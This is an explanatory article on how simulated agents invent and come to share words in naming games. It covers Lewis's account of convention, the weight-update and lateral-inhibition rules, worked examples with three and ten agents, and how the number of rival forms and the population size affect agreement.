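# How simulated agents invent words and come to share them

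## The problem of shared words, and the parts of a simulation

Lexicon formation is the process by which a community comes to use the same words for the same things. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial intelligence, linguistics and physics have studied it with computer simulations. A population of simulated individuals starts with no words. The individuals meet in pairs, make up words when they lack them and learn words from one another. After enough meetings, the whole population typically uses a single vocabulary, even though nobody designed it and each individual encountered only the words used in its own conversations.

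These simulations address the problem of how speakers come to share words. Nothing about a donkey makes "donkey" the right sound for it, and "Esel" serves German speakers just as well. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure built this arbitrariness into his account of the linguistic sign, a two-way link between a concept and a sound pattern. Heredity could in principle determine which signals a species shares. Honeybees signal the position of nectar with a dance whose movements are as arbitrary as any word, and Lepore and Stone point out in *David Lewis on Convention* that a bee may have little alternative but to dance as it does. People plainly have alternatives, since a child picks up whichever language the neighbours speak.

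Explicit agreement fails for a different reason. People would already need a language to reach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Bertrand Russell made this point in 1921, saying that one can hardly suppose "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" met and agreed to call a cow a cow.

The American philosopher David Lewis offered a solution in his book *Convention* (1969). He started from coordination problems, situations in which people do well only if their choices fit together and more than one fitting combination exists. Suppose two friends want to dine together and like two restaurants equally. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same place and 0 if they don't, so each has to go where he expects the other to go. For Lewis, a convention is a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem. Everyone follows it and expects the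 others to follow it, everyone wants full conformity once nearly everyone conforms, and some other regularity would have worked as well. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right and calling a cow "cow" both fit the definition. People can establish a convention without meeting to agree on it, because they can follow precedent. At the first encounter, Lepore and Stone explain, people do whatever occurs to them. Sometimes their choices match, by luck or because one option stands out. They rely on that match the next time, and repeated success creates the expectations that a convention requires.

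The simulations test that last step with far simpler individuals. Lewis's people know a great deal about one another, and critics have objected to this. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the requirement of common knowledge. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their words are still conventional, because with similar effort they could have learned others that served as well. Simulated individuals know even less than Burge's believers. They have no beliefs about one another, only a record of which words have worked. If they still reach agreement, then precedent is enough for agreement and mutual knowledge is not needed, although by Lewis's strict definition the result would not count as a convention.

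### Agents, lexicons and interactions

In *How to Do Experiments in Artificial Language Evolution and Why*, Luc Steels asks how a population can converge on names for a set of objects "without a prior system, a central authority, or telepathy". Most of this research has adopted his form of the question. Steels started much of the field, and the basic parts of its simulations have changed little since.

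An agent is a simulated individual with its own memory and no access to other agents' memories. A meaning is what a speaker wants to convey, such as an object, a property or part of an event. In the simplest simulations, meanings are bare labels such as "obj-3". A form is the signal that carries a meaning, usually an arbitrary string of syllables. In the 2013 doctoral thesis *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, Loetzsch makes each form from three random consonant-vowel syllables, as in "nuzega" and "firopa". An agent's lexicon is the set of meaning-form pairs in its memory. The agent usually stores a weight for each pair, a number that records its confidence in the pair. Many papers call this number a score. Loetzsch's weights run from 0 to 1.

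An interaction is one exchange between a speaker and a hearer. Many papers call it a game, after Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparison of talk with playing games. The program draws two agents at random and gives each a role. The speaker picks a meaning, say one of the objects in front of them both, and utters the form it weights most heavily for that meaning. The hearer looks the form up in its own lexicon and points to the object it takes the speaker to mean. The speaker then confirms the choice or points to the right object. This response is a kind of feedback, which is any sign that tells an agent what the other meant or whether the other understood. Agents learn about each other's lexicons only from feedback and the forms they hear. A speaker without a form for its meaning invents one, a hearer that meets a new form can adopt it, and both may adjust their weights after the exchange. Roles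 change between interactions, so every agent both speaks and listens.

Early in a run, the lexicons are inconsistent. In this made-up example, two agents, A and B, have three objects to name. The numbers are weights.

| Meaning | Agent A's forms | Agent B's forms |
|---|---|---|
| ball | bukopa (0.7), wosogi (0.3) | bukopa (0.8) |
| box | tevaso (0.6) | tevaso (0.5) |
| cup | tevaso (0.4) | ligita (0.5) |

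Agent A has two forms for the ball, which is synonymy (several forms for one meaning). It also has "tevaso" for both the box and the cup, which is homonymy (several meanings for one form). A's memory stores each combination of form and meaning as a separate pair with its own weight, so A has four pairs for its three meanings, and the pairs can compete.

Synonymy is almost unavoidable at the start, because speakers that have never met each invent a form for the same object, and an agent that listens to several of them stores several forms. Homonymy cannot arise if pointing shows the hearer exactly which object the speaker means and no two speakers ever invent the same form. But it can arise when a form stands for one property of an object. If the object is heavy, square and tall, the hearer cannot tell which property the speaker meant, so it may store the wrong one and add the right one later.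 Linguists use "synonym" more loosely, and Loetzsch notes that synonyms in natural languages usually differ slightly in meaning, while competing forms in a simulation mean exactly the same thing.

### What the researcher supplies and what has to emerge

Agreement on forms counts as a result only if the programmer did not build it in, so it matters what agents can do before they first interact. Steels lists some of these abilities for the simplest case: agents can recognise each object, the hearer can indicate which object it has guessed, and agents can recognise and reproduce one another's forms. They also need a memory and a shared script for taking turns. Most simulations give them a common focus of attention too, so that both look at the same few objects and the form must refer to one of them. Loetzsch's simplest simulation goes further and gives both agents the same list of ten objects,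 which removes every problem of perception. Loetzsch acknowledges that the scripted pointing makes up for the agents' inability to work out a speaker's intentions as a child can.

Pairs have the less obvious advantage of working in both directions. An agent that has learned to understand "bukopa" as the ball will also say "bukopa" to refer to the ball. A designer could instead give each agent one table for speaking and another for listening. In 1989, James Hurford compared these options in simulations. Some of his learners imitated other agents' speaking and understanding separately, and some used what they heard for both purposes. According to Loetzsch, the two-way learners clearly did better because their learning task was easier. This gives designers a reason to assume that pairs work in both directions, though it remains an assumption in nearly all later simulations.

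The researcher leaves open which form goes with which meaning, and whether all the agents end up with the same answer. Consensus is the state in which every agent uses the same form for the same meaning. Researchers differ in what they leave open. *Lexical Consensus* (2026), for instance, supplies the artificial words, and the agents have to attach them to what they perceive and come to share the result. The agents are agreeing on what an existing form covers, so their agreement is not evidence about how words are invented.

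Steels warns mainly against a hidden "global hand", an influence on the agents that depends on something no agent could observe. For example, some genetic models of vocabulary compute each agent's fitness from how closely its lexicon resembles everyone else's, and let the fitter agents reproduce. The lexicons converge, but this explains very little, because the model rewards convergence directly and no single agent could have computed the reward. *The synthetic modeling of language origins*, Steels's 1997 survey, addresses the same problem by setting constraints on any realistic model. No agent may see or control the whole population, or look inside another agent. Agents and meanings should also come and go during the run, as they do in a real community. Steels faults a simulation of vowel systems by Berrah and colleagues because its agents could inspect one another's internal states.

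Van Eecke and Beuls (2020), in *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that learning must be local, meaning that only the two agents in an interaction may learn from its outcome. They criticise many neural-network simulations because the agents are not autonomous in this sense, and so may fail to communicate with agents outside the same central control.

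A run that respects all these limits proves only that the abilities in the program are sufficient for agreement. Runs without one of the abilities can show whether agreement depended on it. The simulation shows a possible way for people to have come by their words, but as Steels says himself, it doesn't prove that they did so that way, since several mechanisms might solve the same problem.

### Measuring agreement

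Researchers follow a population's progress with a handful of measures, and agents A and B can illustrate them.

Communicative success is the share of interactions in which the hearer identifies what the speaker meant. With three objects and two possible speakers, A and B can have six different conversations. They understand each other about the ball and the box. But when A wants the cup, it says "tevaso" and B points to the box. When B wants the cup, it says "ligita", which A has never heard. So four of the six conversations succeed, and communicative success is 67%.

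Lexicon size is the number of pairs an agent stores, averaged over the population. A has four pairs and B has three, so the average is 3.5. The smallest size that covers every object here is three, with one pair per object.

Overlap between lexicons is the number of pairs that speaker and hearer have in common, divided by the number of different pairs that either of them has. A and B have two in common (bukopa for the ball, tevaso for the box) out of five, so the overlap is 40%. The measure ignores weights. Loetzsch computes it only for the two agents in the current interaction, because comparing every agent with every other would take too much computing.

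Forms per meaning measures synonymy. It is the number of pairs an agent has divided by the number of meanings it can express. Meanings per form measures homonymy, and is the same number of pairs divided by the number of different forms. A scores 4/3 on both measures and B scores 1. The ideal score is 1 on both, because the agent then has exactly one form for each meaning and one meaning for each form, with no synonyms or homonyms to cause confusion.

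No single measure is enough. Agents that memorise every form ever invented will understand everything they hear, so their communicative success will be perfect even though their lexicons are bloated. In Loetzsch's simulations, success also reached 100% slightly before overlap did, because agents that already chose the same forms when speaking still had old competing forms in memory. Loetzsch still puts success first, arguing that people share a language when they understand one another, whatever is in their heads. Later researchers have used similar measures. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) plots average confidence, agreement and vocabulary size for populations of 2 to 20 agents.

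In the usual chart of such a run, the horizontal axis counts interactions across the whole population. After 1,000 interactions among ten agents, each agent has taken part in about 200 and spoken in about 100. The curves are running averages, which Loetzsch commonly takes over the last 250 interactions, so they lag slightly behind the events. Because the program picks the pairs and topics at random, Loetzsch repeats each simulation ten times and averages the runs.

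### Three research traditions

In artificial intelligence, naming games are simulations in which agents agree on names through paired interactions with feedback. They go back to Steels's *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995). In game theory, researchers study signalling games, which Lewis introduced. A sender knows the state of the world, and a receiver sees only the sender's signal and acts on it. Both gain when the act suits the state. In linguistics, models of transmission between generations train a learner on meaning-form pairs from a parent, then make that learner the parent of the next learner.

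Lepore and Stone illustrate the signalling game with Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British are coming and Revere cannot, so the sexton hangs one lantern in the belfry for an attack by land and two for an attack by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well, and under either code neither man gains by changing his part alone. But some useless arrangements are also stable. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere ignores the belfry, neither can improve matters on his own. So a proof that a good code would be stable does not show that anyone will find it. In *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) write that game theorists analyse which codes are stable, while simulations follow the learning that leads to one. They consider the second problem harder and richer.

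According to *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018), signalling games with learning agents had mostly involved populations of about thirty or fewer. The paper adds that the naming game is simple enough to analyse mathematically, but in many versions the agents name only one object.

Naming games and models of transmission leave out different parts of real life. Loetzsch concedes that people hardly ever build a vocabulary from nothing, as agents in a naming game do; children learn the words already used around them. But Loetzsch argues that models of transmission leave out the shared focus of attention and the speaker's purpose, and that they cannot account for changes within a single generation, when adults who already speak adjust to one another.

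## Simulations with weighted lexicons: one interaction in full, and what each rule does

The standard naming game has only a few rules, and Loetzsch gives them in enough detail to follow one interaction in full. Ten agents start with empty lexicons and have ten objects to name, obj-1 to obj-10. Pointing identifies an object exactly, so the agents only have to agree on which form goes with which object.

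Loetzsch writes each entry in a lexicon as a triple ⟨m, f, γ⟩ of meaning, form and weight, such as ⟨ball, "bukopa", 0.7⟩.

### The rules of one interaction

Once the program has picked a speaker and a hearer, the interaction goes through six steps.

1. The speaker picks one of the ten objects at random. This object is the topic.
2. The speaker looks up all its forms for the topic and chooses the one with the highest weight. If several forms tie, it picks one of them at random.
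3. If the speaker has no form for the topic, it invents one and stores it at a weight of 0.5. The program never generates the same form twice.
4. The hearer looks up the form it has heard. If the form is in its lexicon, the hearer points to the object that goes with it, and the speaker confirms the choice. If the form is missing, the hearer signals failure and the speaker points to the topic.
5. A hearer that did not have the form adopts it, storing it with the topic at a weight of 0.5.
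6. Both agents align their lexicons by changing their weights.

The changes in the last step depend on how the interaction went:

| Outcome | The pair that the agent used | Competing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1 | fall by 0.2 |
| Failure | falls by 0.1 | stay the same |

A pair's competitors are the other forms that the agent has for the same meaning. Lowering their weights after a success is called lateral inhibition, a term from neuroscience, where an active nerve cell dampens its neighbours. An agent deletes any pair whose weight falls to 0. Loetzsch lowers competitors' weights by 0.1 when defining the rule, but gives 0.2 when discussing the values common in the literature. Lexicons shrank to the same size with either value.

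Because pointing is exact, an interaction in this game fails only when the hearer doesn't have the form. The hearer then has no weight to lower, so the penalty for failure always applies to the speaker. An agent that invents a form is penalized immediately, because no other agent can know the form yet.

### Three agents settle on a name

Three agents and one object are enough to show all the rules. A invents "fuzobi" for the object, C independently invents "kalige", and B hears both. The table gives every weight after each interaction.

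| | Speaker and hearer | Form | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | fuzobi | failure | fuzobi 0.4 | fuzobi 0.5 | no forms |
| 2 | C to B | kalige | failure | fuzobi 0.4 | fuzobi 0.5, kalige 0.5 | kalige 0.4 |
| 3 | A to B | fuzobi | success | fuzobi 0.5 | fuzobi 0.6, kalige 0.3 | kalige 0.4 |
| 4 | B to C | fuzobi | failure | fuzobi 0.5 | fuzobi 0.5, kalige 0.3 | fuzobi 0.5, kalige 0.4 |
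| 5 | B to C | fuzobi | success | fuzobi 0.5 | fuzobi 0.6, kalige 0.1 | fuzobi 0.6, kalige 0.2 |
| 6 | C to A | fuzobi | success | fuzobi 0.6 | fuzobi 0.6, kalige 0.1 | fuzobi 0.7 |
| 7 | A to B | fuzobi | success | fuzobi 0.7 | fuzobi 0.7 | fuzobi 0.7 |

In the first interaction, A invents "fuzobi" with a weight of 0.5, fails to make itself understood, and lowers the weight to 0.4. B adopts the word at 0.5, so B now gives it a higher weight than A does. The same thing happens when C invents "kalige".

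Before the third interaction, B has both forms at 0.5 and would choose between them by chance. When A uses "fuzobi" and B understands, B raises it to 0.6 and lowers "kalige" by 0.2, to 0.3. If C had spoken to B instead, the same rules would have put "kalige" at 0.6 and "fuzobi" at 0.3. Neither form is better than the other, and B now prefers "fuzobi" only because the program randomly drew A as the speaker.

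The fourth interaction fails, and C adopts "fuzobi" with a weight of 0.5. C's own form, "kalige", has a weight of 0.4 after failing once, so C now prefers "fuzobi", even though it has not yet succeeded with that form. Two successes later, C's weight for "kalige" reaches 0 and C deletes the form it invented. B does the same in the seventh interaction, when its remaining weight of 0.1 falls below 0.

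No agent counts how many others favour each form, and agent A never hears "kalige". Between them, the three agents hold five pairs after the fourth interaction and three after the seventh. The number of pairs also rises and then falls, on a larger scale, when the population has to agree on ten names.

### Ten agents and ten objects

Loetzsch ran the game with ten agents and ten objects for 2,500 interactions, and averaged the results of ten runs. Early on, most conversations fail. In one run's log of interactions 100 to 114, five of the fifteen succeed, and the speakers use three different forms for obj-3 alone. In interaction 101, agent 3 says "wosogi" for that object to agent 7, which has never heard it and adopts it with a weight of 0.5. In interaction 105, agent 2 says "xiliza" to agent 7 for the same object. Agent 7 already knows that form, so the conversation succeeds and, under the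 rules, agent 7's weight for "wosogi" drops to 0.3.

Lexicons grew until about interaction 300, when the average agent stored about 22 pairs, or 2.2 forms per object. After that, the agents deleted more pairs than they added. Communicative success reached 80% after about 600 interactions and 100% after about 1,500. By then, each agent had taken part in about 300 interactions, or 30 per object, and the average lexicon had shrunk to ten pairs, one for each object. Loetzsch also tracked the share of interactions in which either agent added or deleted a pair. This share started near 1 and reached 0 only at about interaction 2,000, when the agents had deleted the last of their old forms.

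*Simple models of distributed co-ordination* (Kaplan, 2005) also simulated ten agents and ten meanings, and the population reached an efficient shared lexicon in a similar time, by about interaction 1,600. This was a single run, and the rules differed in some respects. Only the hearer changed its weights, and the agents drew their forms from a fixed stock of 100. The similar time suggests that agreement doesn't depend on the speaker also adjusting its weights.

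The word that leads early may not win. Loetzsch prints the lexicons of four agents after 250 interactions, and only one of them has "gokaso" for obj-3, with a weight of 0.4, the same as two other forms. By interaction 2,000 all four call the object "gokaso", with a weight of 1. In another run, "sezeba" and "bukopa" competed for obj-3 until about interaction 1,000, and the last agent to keep "bukopa" gave it up at about 1,800. One agent deleted the eventual winner, "sezeba", around interaction 400 and adopted it again about a hundred interactions later. The same agent later re-adopted "bukopa" after deleting it, understood it once as a hearer and lowered the weight of "sezeba" as a result. Agents keep no record of deleted forms, so a form that is adopted again starts at a weight of 0.5, like any new one.

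*The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Steels, 1998) describes the feedback loop that nevertheless leads the agents to agree. Speakers use a form more often when its weight is higher, so more hearers know it and it succeeds more often. Small differences grow until one form has taken over. In Steels's run with 20 agents and 20 objects, the most popular form for one object was "de" after 500 interactions, preferred by 10% of agents, then "bopo" near interaction 1,000, preferred by 20%. Three thousand interactions later, 95% preferred a third form, "ki".

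### What happens without each rule

Loetzsch then replaced the rules for changing weights with four alternatives and kept everything else the same.

Without any alignment, every weight stays at 0.5, so a speaker with several forms for an object picks one at random. The population still reached almost complete communicative success after 2,500 interactions, later than under any other rule. But the average agent ended with more than 50 pairs and never deleted any. The vocabularies grow this large because an agent is equally likely to be the speaker or the hearer the first time it takes part in an interaction about a given object. A speaker has to invent a form and a hearer adopts one, so on average half of the ten agents invent a form for each object. That makes five forms per object and 50 in all, and without alignment every agent has to learn all of them. In *A Practical Guide to Studying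 Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games*, Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls (2019) warn of the same result in a harder game, in which agents name colours and have to form the colour categories themselves. They write that without alignment the vocabularies "become enormous in size" and the categories never come to match.

Suppose instead that agents raise the weight of the pair they used by 0.1 after a success and lower it by 0.1 after a failure, but leave competitors alone. This is close to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. *Language games meet multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Van Eecke, Beuls and colleagues, 2022) restates the standard naming game in those terms. Under this rule, lexicons settled at about 33 pairs. Failures remove some forms early in the run, when many hearers don't know them. Once every hearer knows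 a form, it can no longer fail, so its weight never falls again. Several forms for the same object reach a weight of 1.0, and speakers choose among them at random. Speakers stop using the other remaining forms, which stay in memory at their last weight.

Lateral inhibition removes these leftovers, because a success also lowers the weights of pairs that neither agent used. This makes the vocabulary smaller but does not help agents understand one another sooner. Loetzsch reports that success came much faster without inhibition, although a later test in the same thesis found almost no difference.

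Constant decay is a gentler way to clear out unused forms. Agents reward or punish the pair they used, and every pair in the lexicon also loses a little weight, 0.05 divided by the number of pairs. Forms that agents use successfully gain more than they lose, and the others gradually disappear. Loetzsch calls this "blind" inhibition because the agent needn't know which pairs compete, but notes that the decay rate is hard to set. Fast decay deletes well-established names that don't come up for a while, and slow decay leaves synonyms in memory for a long time.

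The rule also depends on all objects coming up about equally often. An agent with ten pairs subtracts 0.005 from the weight of each pair per interaction and adds 0.1 to the pair it uses successfully. A name therefore keeps its weight only if the agent uses it successfully at least once every 20 interactions. With ten objects chosen evenly, each comes up about once every ten interactions, which is often enough. An object that came up less than half as often as average would gradually lose its name, even if the whole population agreed on it. Lateral inhibition avoids this because a name loses weight only when a rival name for the same object succeeds.

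Under the last alternative, weights never change. The first time an agent uses a form successfully, as speaker or hearer, it deletes every other form it has for that object. Loetzsch was surprised that the population still reached complete success and a stable lexicon, only a bit later than under the other rules. Lexicons peaked at about 16 pairs, compared with 22 under lateral inhibition, because each success immediately deletes the synonyms. The minimal naming game, which physicists analysed in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, uses this rule.

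Under the deletion rule, a single success can make an agent forget forms that other agents are still using. In the three-agent example, B understands "fuzobi" in the third interaction and immediately forgets "kalige". If C speaks next and says "kalige", B fails to understand and has to learn the form again. With weights, B still has "kalige" at 0.3 and understands. This relearning is a likely reason why agreement came a little later with deletion, though Loetzsch doesn't test this explanation.

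### Choosing the strongest form

Even when Loetzsch removed the rules for changing weights, speakers still chose the form with the highest weight. Kaplan tested that choice separately, in models simple enough to reason about. A hundred agents have two possible forms for one thing, and half of them start out using each. In each interaction, a speaker produces one form and the hearer updates its memory, without any pointing or feedback.

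In one model, agents say whatever they last heard. They all agree in the end, but only after long swings back and forth, because a user of one form is as likely to convert a user of the other as to be converted. Having more users gives a form no advantage, so the numbers drift at random until one form happens to disappear. Drifting twice as far takes about four times as many steps, so doubling the population should quadruple the time to agreement, and it did in Kaplan's simulations. Some populations even ended up with the form that only one agent in eight had used at the start.

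In another model, agents count how often they have heard each form and always say the more frequent one. Even when two agents already agree, a conversation adds to the hearer's count and makes the hearer slower to switch forms. The majority form therefore spreads faster and faster. The time to agreement grew roughly in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of agents, so doubling the population only slightly more than doubles the time.

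Kaplan's third model uses the same counts, but speakers choose each form in proportion to its count. An agent that has heard one form 60% of the time says it 60% of the time. After some initial drift, the population kept its mixture of forms and did not reach consensus, because this rule reproduces the existing proportions without increasing the share of the more common forms.

Agents can still reach agreement when they choose forms probabilistically. Eryılmaz (2011), in *Bootstrapping Shared Vocabulary in a Population*, combined probabilistic choice between weighted forms with lateral inhibition, and many combinations of step sizes led to agreement, though others did not. Lateral inhibition lowers the weights of competing forms, which exaggerates the leading form's advantage. Kaplan's proportional speakers lacked this exaggeration. For agents to agree, some rule must favour the leading form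 beyond its share of use, and either choosing the strongest form or lateral inhibition can do this.

### How much the numbers matter

Loetzsch varied each step size in turn over a series of runs and found that the values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 are largely arbitrary.

| Step | Values that worked about equally well | What happens outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success | 0.05 to 1 | with smaller rewards, forms struggle to reach high weights |
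| Penalty for failure | 0 to 0.2 | with larger penalties, agents delete new forms too soon |
| Penalty for competitors | 0.1 to 1 | with smaller penalties, agents are slower to drop synonyms or keep them |

The penalty for competing forms had almost no effect on communicative success, even when it was set to 0. It affected only how soon agents dropped their synonyms. The reward has to be large enough to offset the two penalties. Otherwise, a form loses more from occasional failures and from competing forms' successes than it gains from its own successes.

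The penalty for failure can do harm. An inventor's first use of its form always fails, so with a penalty of 0.5 the inventor would delete the form right after using it, and only the hearer would remember it. Agents did just as well with no penalty. In this game a failure means only that this hearer has not yet learned the form, and the hearer then learns it immediately, so the speaker has little reason to lower the form's weight.

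Other researchers choose different values and define competitors differently. In *Perspective alignment in spatial language*, weights rise or fall by 0.05, and a pair's competitors are the agent's other meanings for the same form. Hearers in that simulation must infer what words mean, so a form can acquire several meanings. In 1998, Steels had the speaker lower the weights of its other forms for the topic, and the hearer lower the weights of its other meanings for the form it had heard. Because agents swap roles, each one weakens both kinds of competitor. In Kaplan's simulation with ten meanings, the hearer lowers the weights of both kinds after every success.

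If almost any step size produces the same result in these models, we cannot use that result to work out which step size is right for people.

### Larger and changing populations

Loetzsch repeated the game with populations of 10, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 agents, and compared them by the number of interactions per agent. In every population, success followed an S-shaped curve. It rose slowly while agents invented forms, climbed steeply as some forms gained an advantage over others, and levelled off at complete success.

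The number of interactions each agent needs grows slowly with the size of the population. Kaplan found that the total number of interactions in simulations of the ten-meaning kind was roughly proportional to the number of meanings times N log N, where N is the number of agents. The number per agent therefore grows roughly as log N, so an agent among 1,000 needs about three times as many interactions as an agent among ten. Kaplan offers this only as a first approximation. The formula fitted to the results also contains a term that grows with the square of the number of meanings, which would matter for large vocabularies.

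Memory is a bigger problem. Lexicon size peaked higher in larger populations because more agents invented forms before they had heard any. By the same calculation that gave five forms per object for ten agents, a population of 1,000 would invent about 500 per object. Without alignment, every agent would eventually have to store all of them, or 5,000 pairs for ten objects, which makes the no-alignment rule impractical at that size.

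Adding objects has a simpler effect, because agents settle on a name for each object independently, so 20 names take twice as long as ten. Many researchers therefore study the naming game with a single object, since more objects would only add computing time. Loetzsch also cites mathematical proofs that the game always converges.

Steels also tested whether a weighted lexicon survives turnover in the population. Once 20 agents had agreed on names for 20 objects, he began replacing them with new agents that had empty lexicons. With one replacement every 100 interactions, the lexicon stayed unchanged and success stayed high. With one every ten interactions, the lexicon broke down because newcomers invented forms that had no time to spread. At the slower rate, an agent stays for 2,000 interactions on average and takes part in about 200 of them, or ten for each object. At the faster rate, it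 takes part in only about 20, or one for each object, so it has little chance to learn the names and pass them on before it is replaced.

New objects had a similar effect. The population kept up when one meaning changed every 1,000 interactions, but success fell sharply at one every 100 and recovered when the rate went back down. Newcomers needed no special learning rule. A newcomer adopts the established form from the first speaker it hears, and if it invents its own, it keeps meeting partners that use the established one.

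### What the weights are for

Van Eecke and Beuls describe alignment as rewarding the words that succeed and punishing those that fail, but agents in the naming game can succeed without adjusting weights. Agents with fixed weights came to understand one another, and agents that deleted the losing forms reached a single name for every object. *Complexity Reduction in the Negotiation of New Lexical Conventions* (2018) uses the minimal naming game and notes that it behaves much like basic lateral inhibition but has no parameters, whereas lateral inhibition has three.

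The weights have two smaller uses. A speaker can choose the form that has worked best, whereas an agent with fixed weights has to choose at random among all the forms it has kept. An agent can also abandon a form gradually, so it still understands speakers who have not yet changed. However, the agent has to store a number with every pair and, at the peak, about six more pairs than it would under immediate deletion. For ten agents naming ten objects, the gain in speed hardly justifies the added complexity.

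The argument for using weights depends on games in which a hearer cannot be sure what a form means. In Loetzsch's naming game, pointing makes the meaning clear before the agent stores anything, so the agent doesn't need weights to track uncertainty about meaning.

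## Simulations that vary how new forms are invented

In the standard naming game, a speaker invents a form whenever it has none for an object, the program ensures that no form is invented twice, and invention stops once every agent has a form for every object. A programmer can choose different rules for when an agent invents, what it builds the form from, whether anything checks the form against words already in use, and whether invention ever ends. These choices affect how many rival forms the population has to eliminate and whether its vocabulary can still change after everyone agrees.

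### Naming neighbours on a grid

The first naming game made invention rare. In *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary*, Steels put five agents on a grid, all facing north, and had them identify one another by name or by position. They had eleven meanings to express: the five agents and the relations front, behind, left, right, side (level with the viewer) and straight (directly ahead or behind). A description by position starts by naming the agent whose viewpoint it uses, so "a-25, front, right" means the agent ahead of a-25 and to its right.

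A speaker without a word for its meaning said nothing, and afterwards invented a one-syllable word with a probability of 0.05. Agents kept only one word per meaning and had no weights. After using a word in five conversations, an agent calculated the share that had succeeded. The higher the share, the less likely it was to change the word. It always kept a word that had succeeded all five times, probably kept one that had succeeded three times, and probably changed one that had succeeded twice. An agent that changed its word adopted the one from its latest conversation.

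Hearers were also selective, storing a new word only if pointing had already shown them its meaning, they had no word for that meaning, and they did not use the word for anything else.

Steels printed the vocabulary of one run at intervals. The table gives five of the eleven meanings, with the number of agents using each word.

| Meaning | After 200 conversations | After 500 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
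| agent a-21 | no word (5) | ti (5) | ti (5) |
| agent a-22 | ga (3), no word (2) | ga (4), no word (1) | ga (5) |
| agent a-23 | ba (2), gu (1), ne (1), li (1) | ba (3), pi (1), no word (1) | ba (5) |
| agent a-25 | bi (2), le (1), ju (1), mi (1) | bu (1), bi (1), le (1), no word (2) | bu (3), bi (2) |
| front | zi (1) | xo (3), zi (1), no word (1) | xo (5) |

After 200 conversations, no agent had a name for agent a-21, but after 500 they all used the same one. Agent a-25 had four names at the start and still had two after 1,000 conversations. Words for directions came later than names, because describing something by its position requires a name for the viewpoint. After 1,000 conversations, all five agents agreed on words for eight of the eleven meanings, and about 80% of conversations succeeded. They took 3,000 conversations to agree on a word for the last meaning.

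Steels then added a sixth agent, a-26, with an empty lexicon. Because the agents also name agents, its arrival added a new meaning. After 300 conversations, a-26 used the group's word for eight of the eleven old meanings, had no word for two, and had its own word for a-21. Two of the older agents had started to call the newcomer "re", the name it used for itself. The group already had an established name for a-21, but no competing name for the newcomer. The average success rate hardly changed. These results come from one newcomer in one small group.

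### How many rival forms to expect

Three of Steels's five agents each had four different names after 200 conversations, even though invention was rare. In the standard game, N agents invent about N/2 forms for each object, because an agent is equally likely to be the speaker, which invents a form, or the hearer, which adopts one, in its first interaction about that object. The number stays close to N/2 because exactly one agent invents a form whenever two agents without one meet. Its standard deviation is about √(N/8), so 1,000 agents will nearly always invent between 475 and 525 forms. Invention ends when the last agent has had its first interaction, which takes about 3,700 interactions on average for 1,000 agents and one object.

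Making invention less likely should cut the number of rivals, because agents without a form then mostly wait, and while they wait they hear the few forms already in circulation. Suppose that the standard rules hold except that a speaker without a form invents one with probability p and otherwise stays silent. Comparing how many agents get their first form by inventing with how many get it by listening gives, for a large population, the share of agents that invent:

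p/(1 − p) × ln((1 + p)/(2p))

As p approaches 1, the number of forms invented per agent approaches one half, as expected. At Steels's value of 0.05 it is about 0.12, so 1,000 agents would invent about 124 forms instead of 500. The drawback is a longer initial period in which most speakers have no word to use.

Steels's own agents got little of this benefit, probably because his hearers could learn a word only after pointing, and many conversations began without it. Agents that rarely learn from others have more time to invent words for themselves.

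### When two agents invent the same form

Loetzsch's program bans repeated forms, which rules out accidental homonymy. No single agent could enforce this ban, because it doesn't know what agents it hasn't met have invented. Strictly speaking, then, the ban is a small case of the "global hand" that Steels warned against. Whether it matters depends on how many possible forms there are.

Suppose that agents build forms from 20 consonants and 5 vowels, which makes 100 possible syllables, and that nothing prevents repeats. Ten agents naming ten objects invent about 50 forms, five for each object, which make 1,125 pairs of forms for different objects. If F forms are possible, each pair has a 1/F chance of being identical, so the chance of at least one clash is about 1 − e^(−1125/F). A population of 1,000 invents about 5,000 forms, which make about 11 million such pairs.

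| Length of form | Possible forms | Chance of any clash, 10 agents | Expected clashing pairs, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One syllable | 100 | almost certain | about 112,500 |
| Two syllables | 10,000 | 11% | about 1,125 |
| Three syllables | 1,000,000 | 0.11% | about 11 |

With three-syllable forms, Loetzsch could have dropped the ban and hardly ever seen a difference. With one syllable, homonyms would have been everywhere.

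An inventor could check a new form against its own lexicon, but this catches only some of the clashes. In about nine out of ten clashing pairs, the two forms come from different inventors, and in those cases the check works only if the later inventor has already heard the earlier one's word. Steels's hearers did the checking instead, refusing any word they already used for something else. This keeps each agent from using one word for two things, but conversations fail until one side changes its word.

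If there are fewer forms than meanings, some forms must keep several meanings even when all agents agree on the vocabulary. With equal numbers of forms and meanings, a vocabulary without homonyms is possible, but agents won't find it by choosing forms at random. If each of 40 meanings received a random form from a set of 40, the vocabulary would contain only about 25 different forms. Many neural agents work under a similar limit because their designers give them a fixed set of symbols and they cannot invent others.

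### Letting the speaker choose the topic

*Complexity Reduction in the Negotiation of New Lexical Conventions* studies this case with 40 agents, 40 meanings and 40 forms. After a success, the agents delete the meaning's other forms, as in the minimal naming game, but they also delete the form's other meanings, so both synonyms and homonyms can disappear. When the program picks topics at random, lexicons first grow far beyond the 40 form-meaning pairs that the agents need, then slowly shrink.

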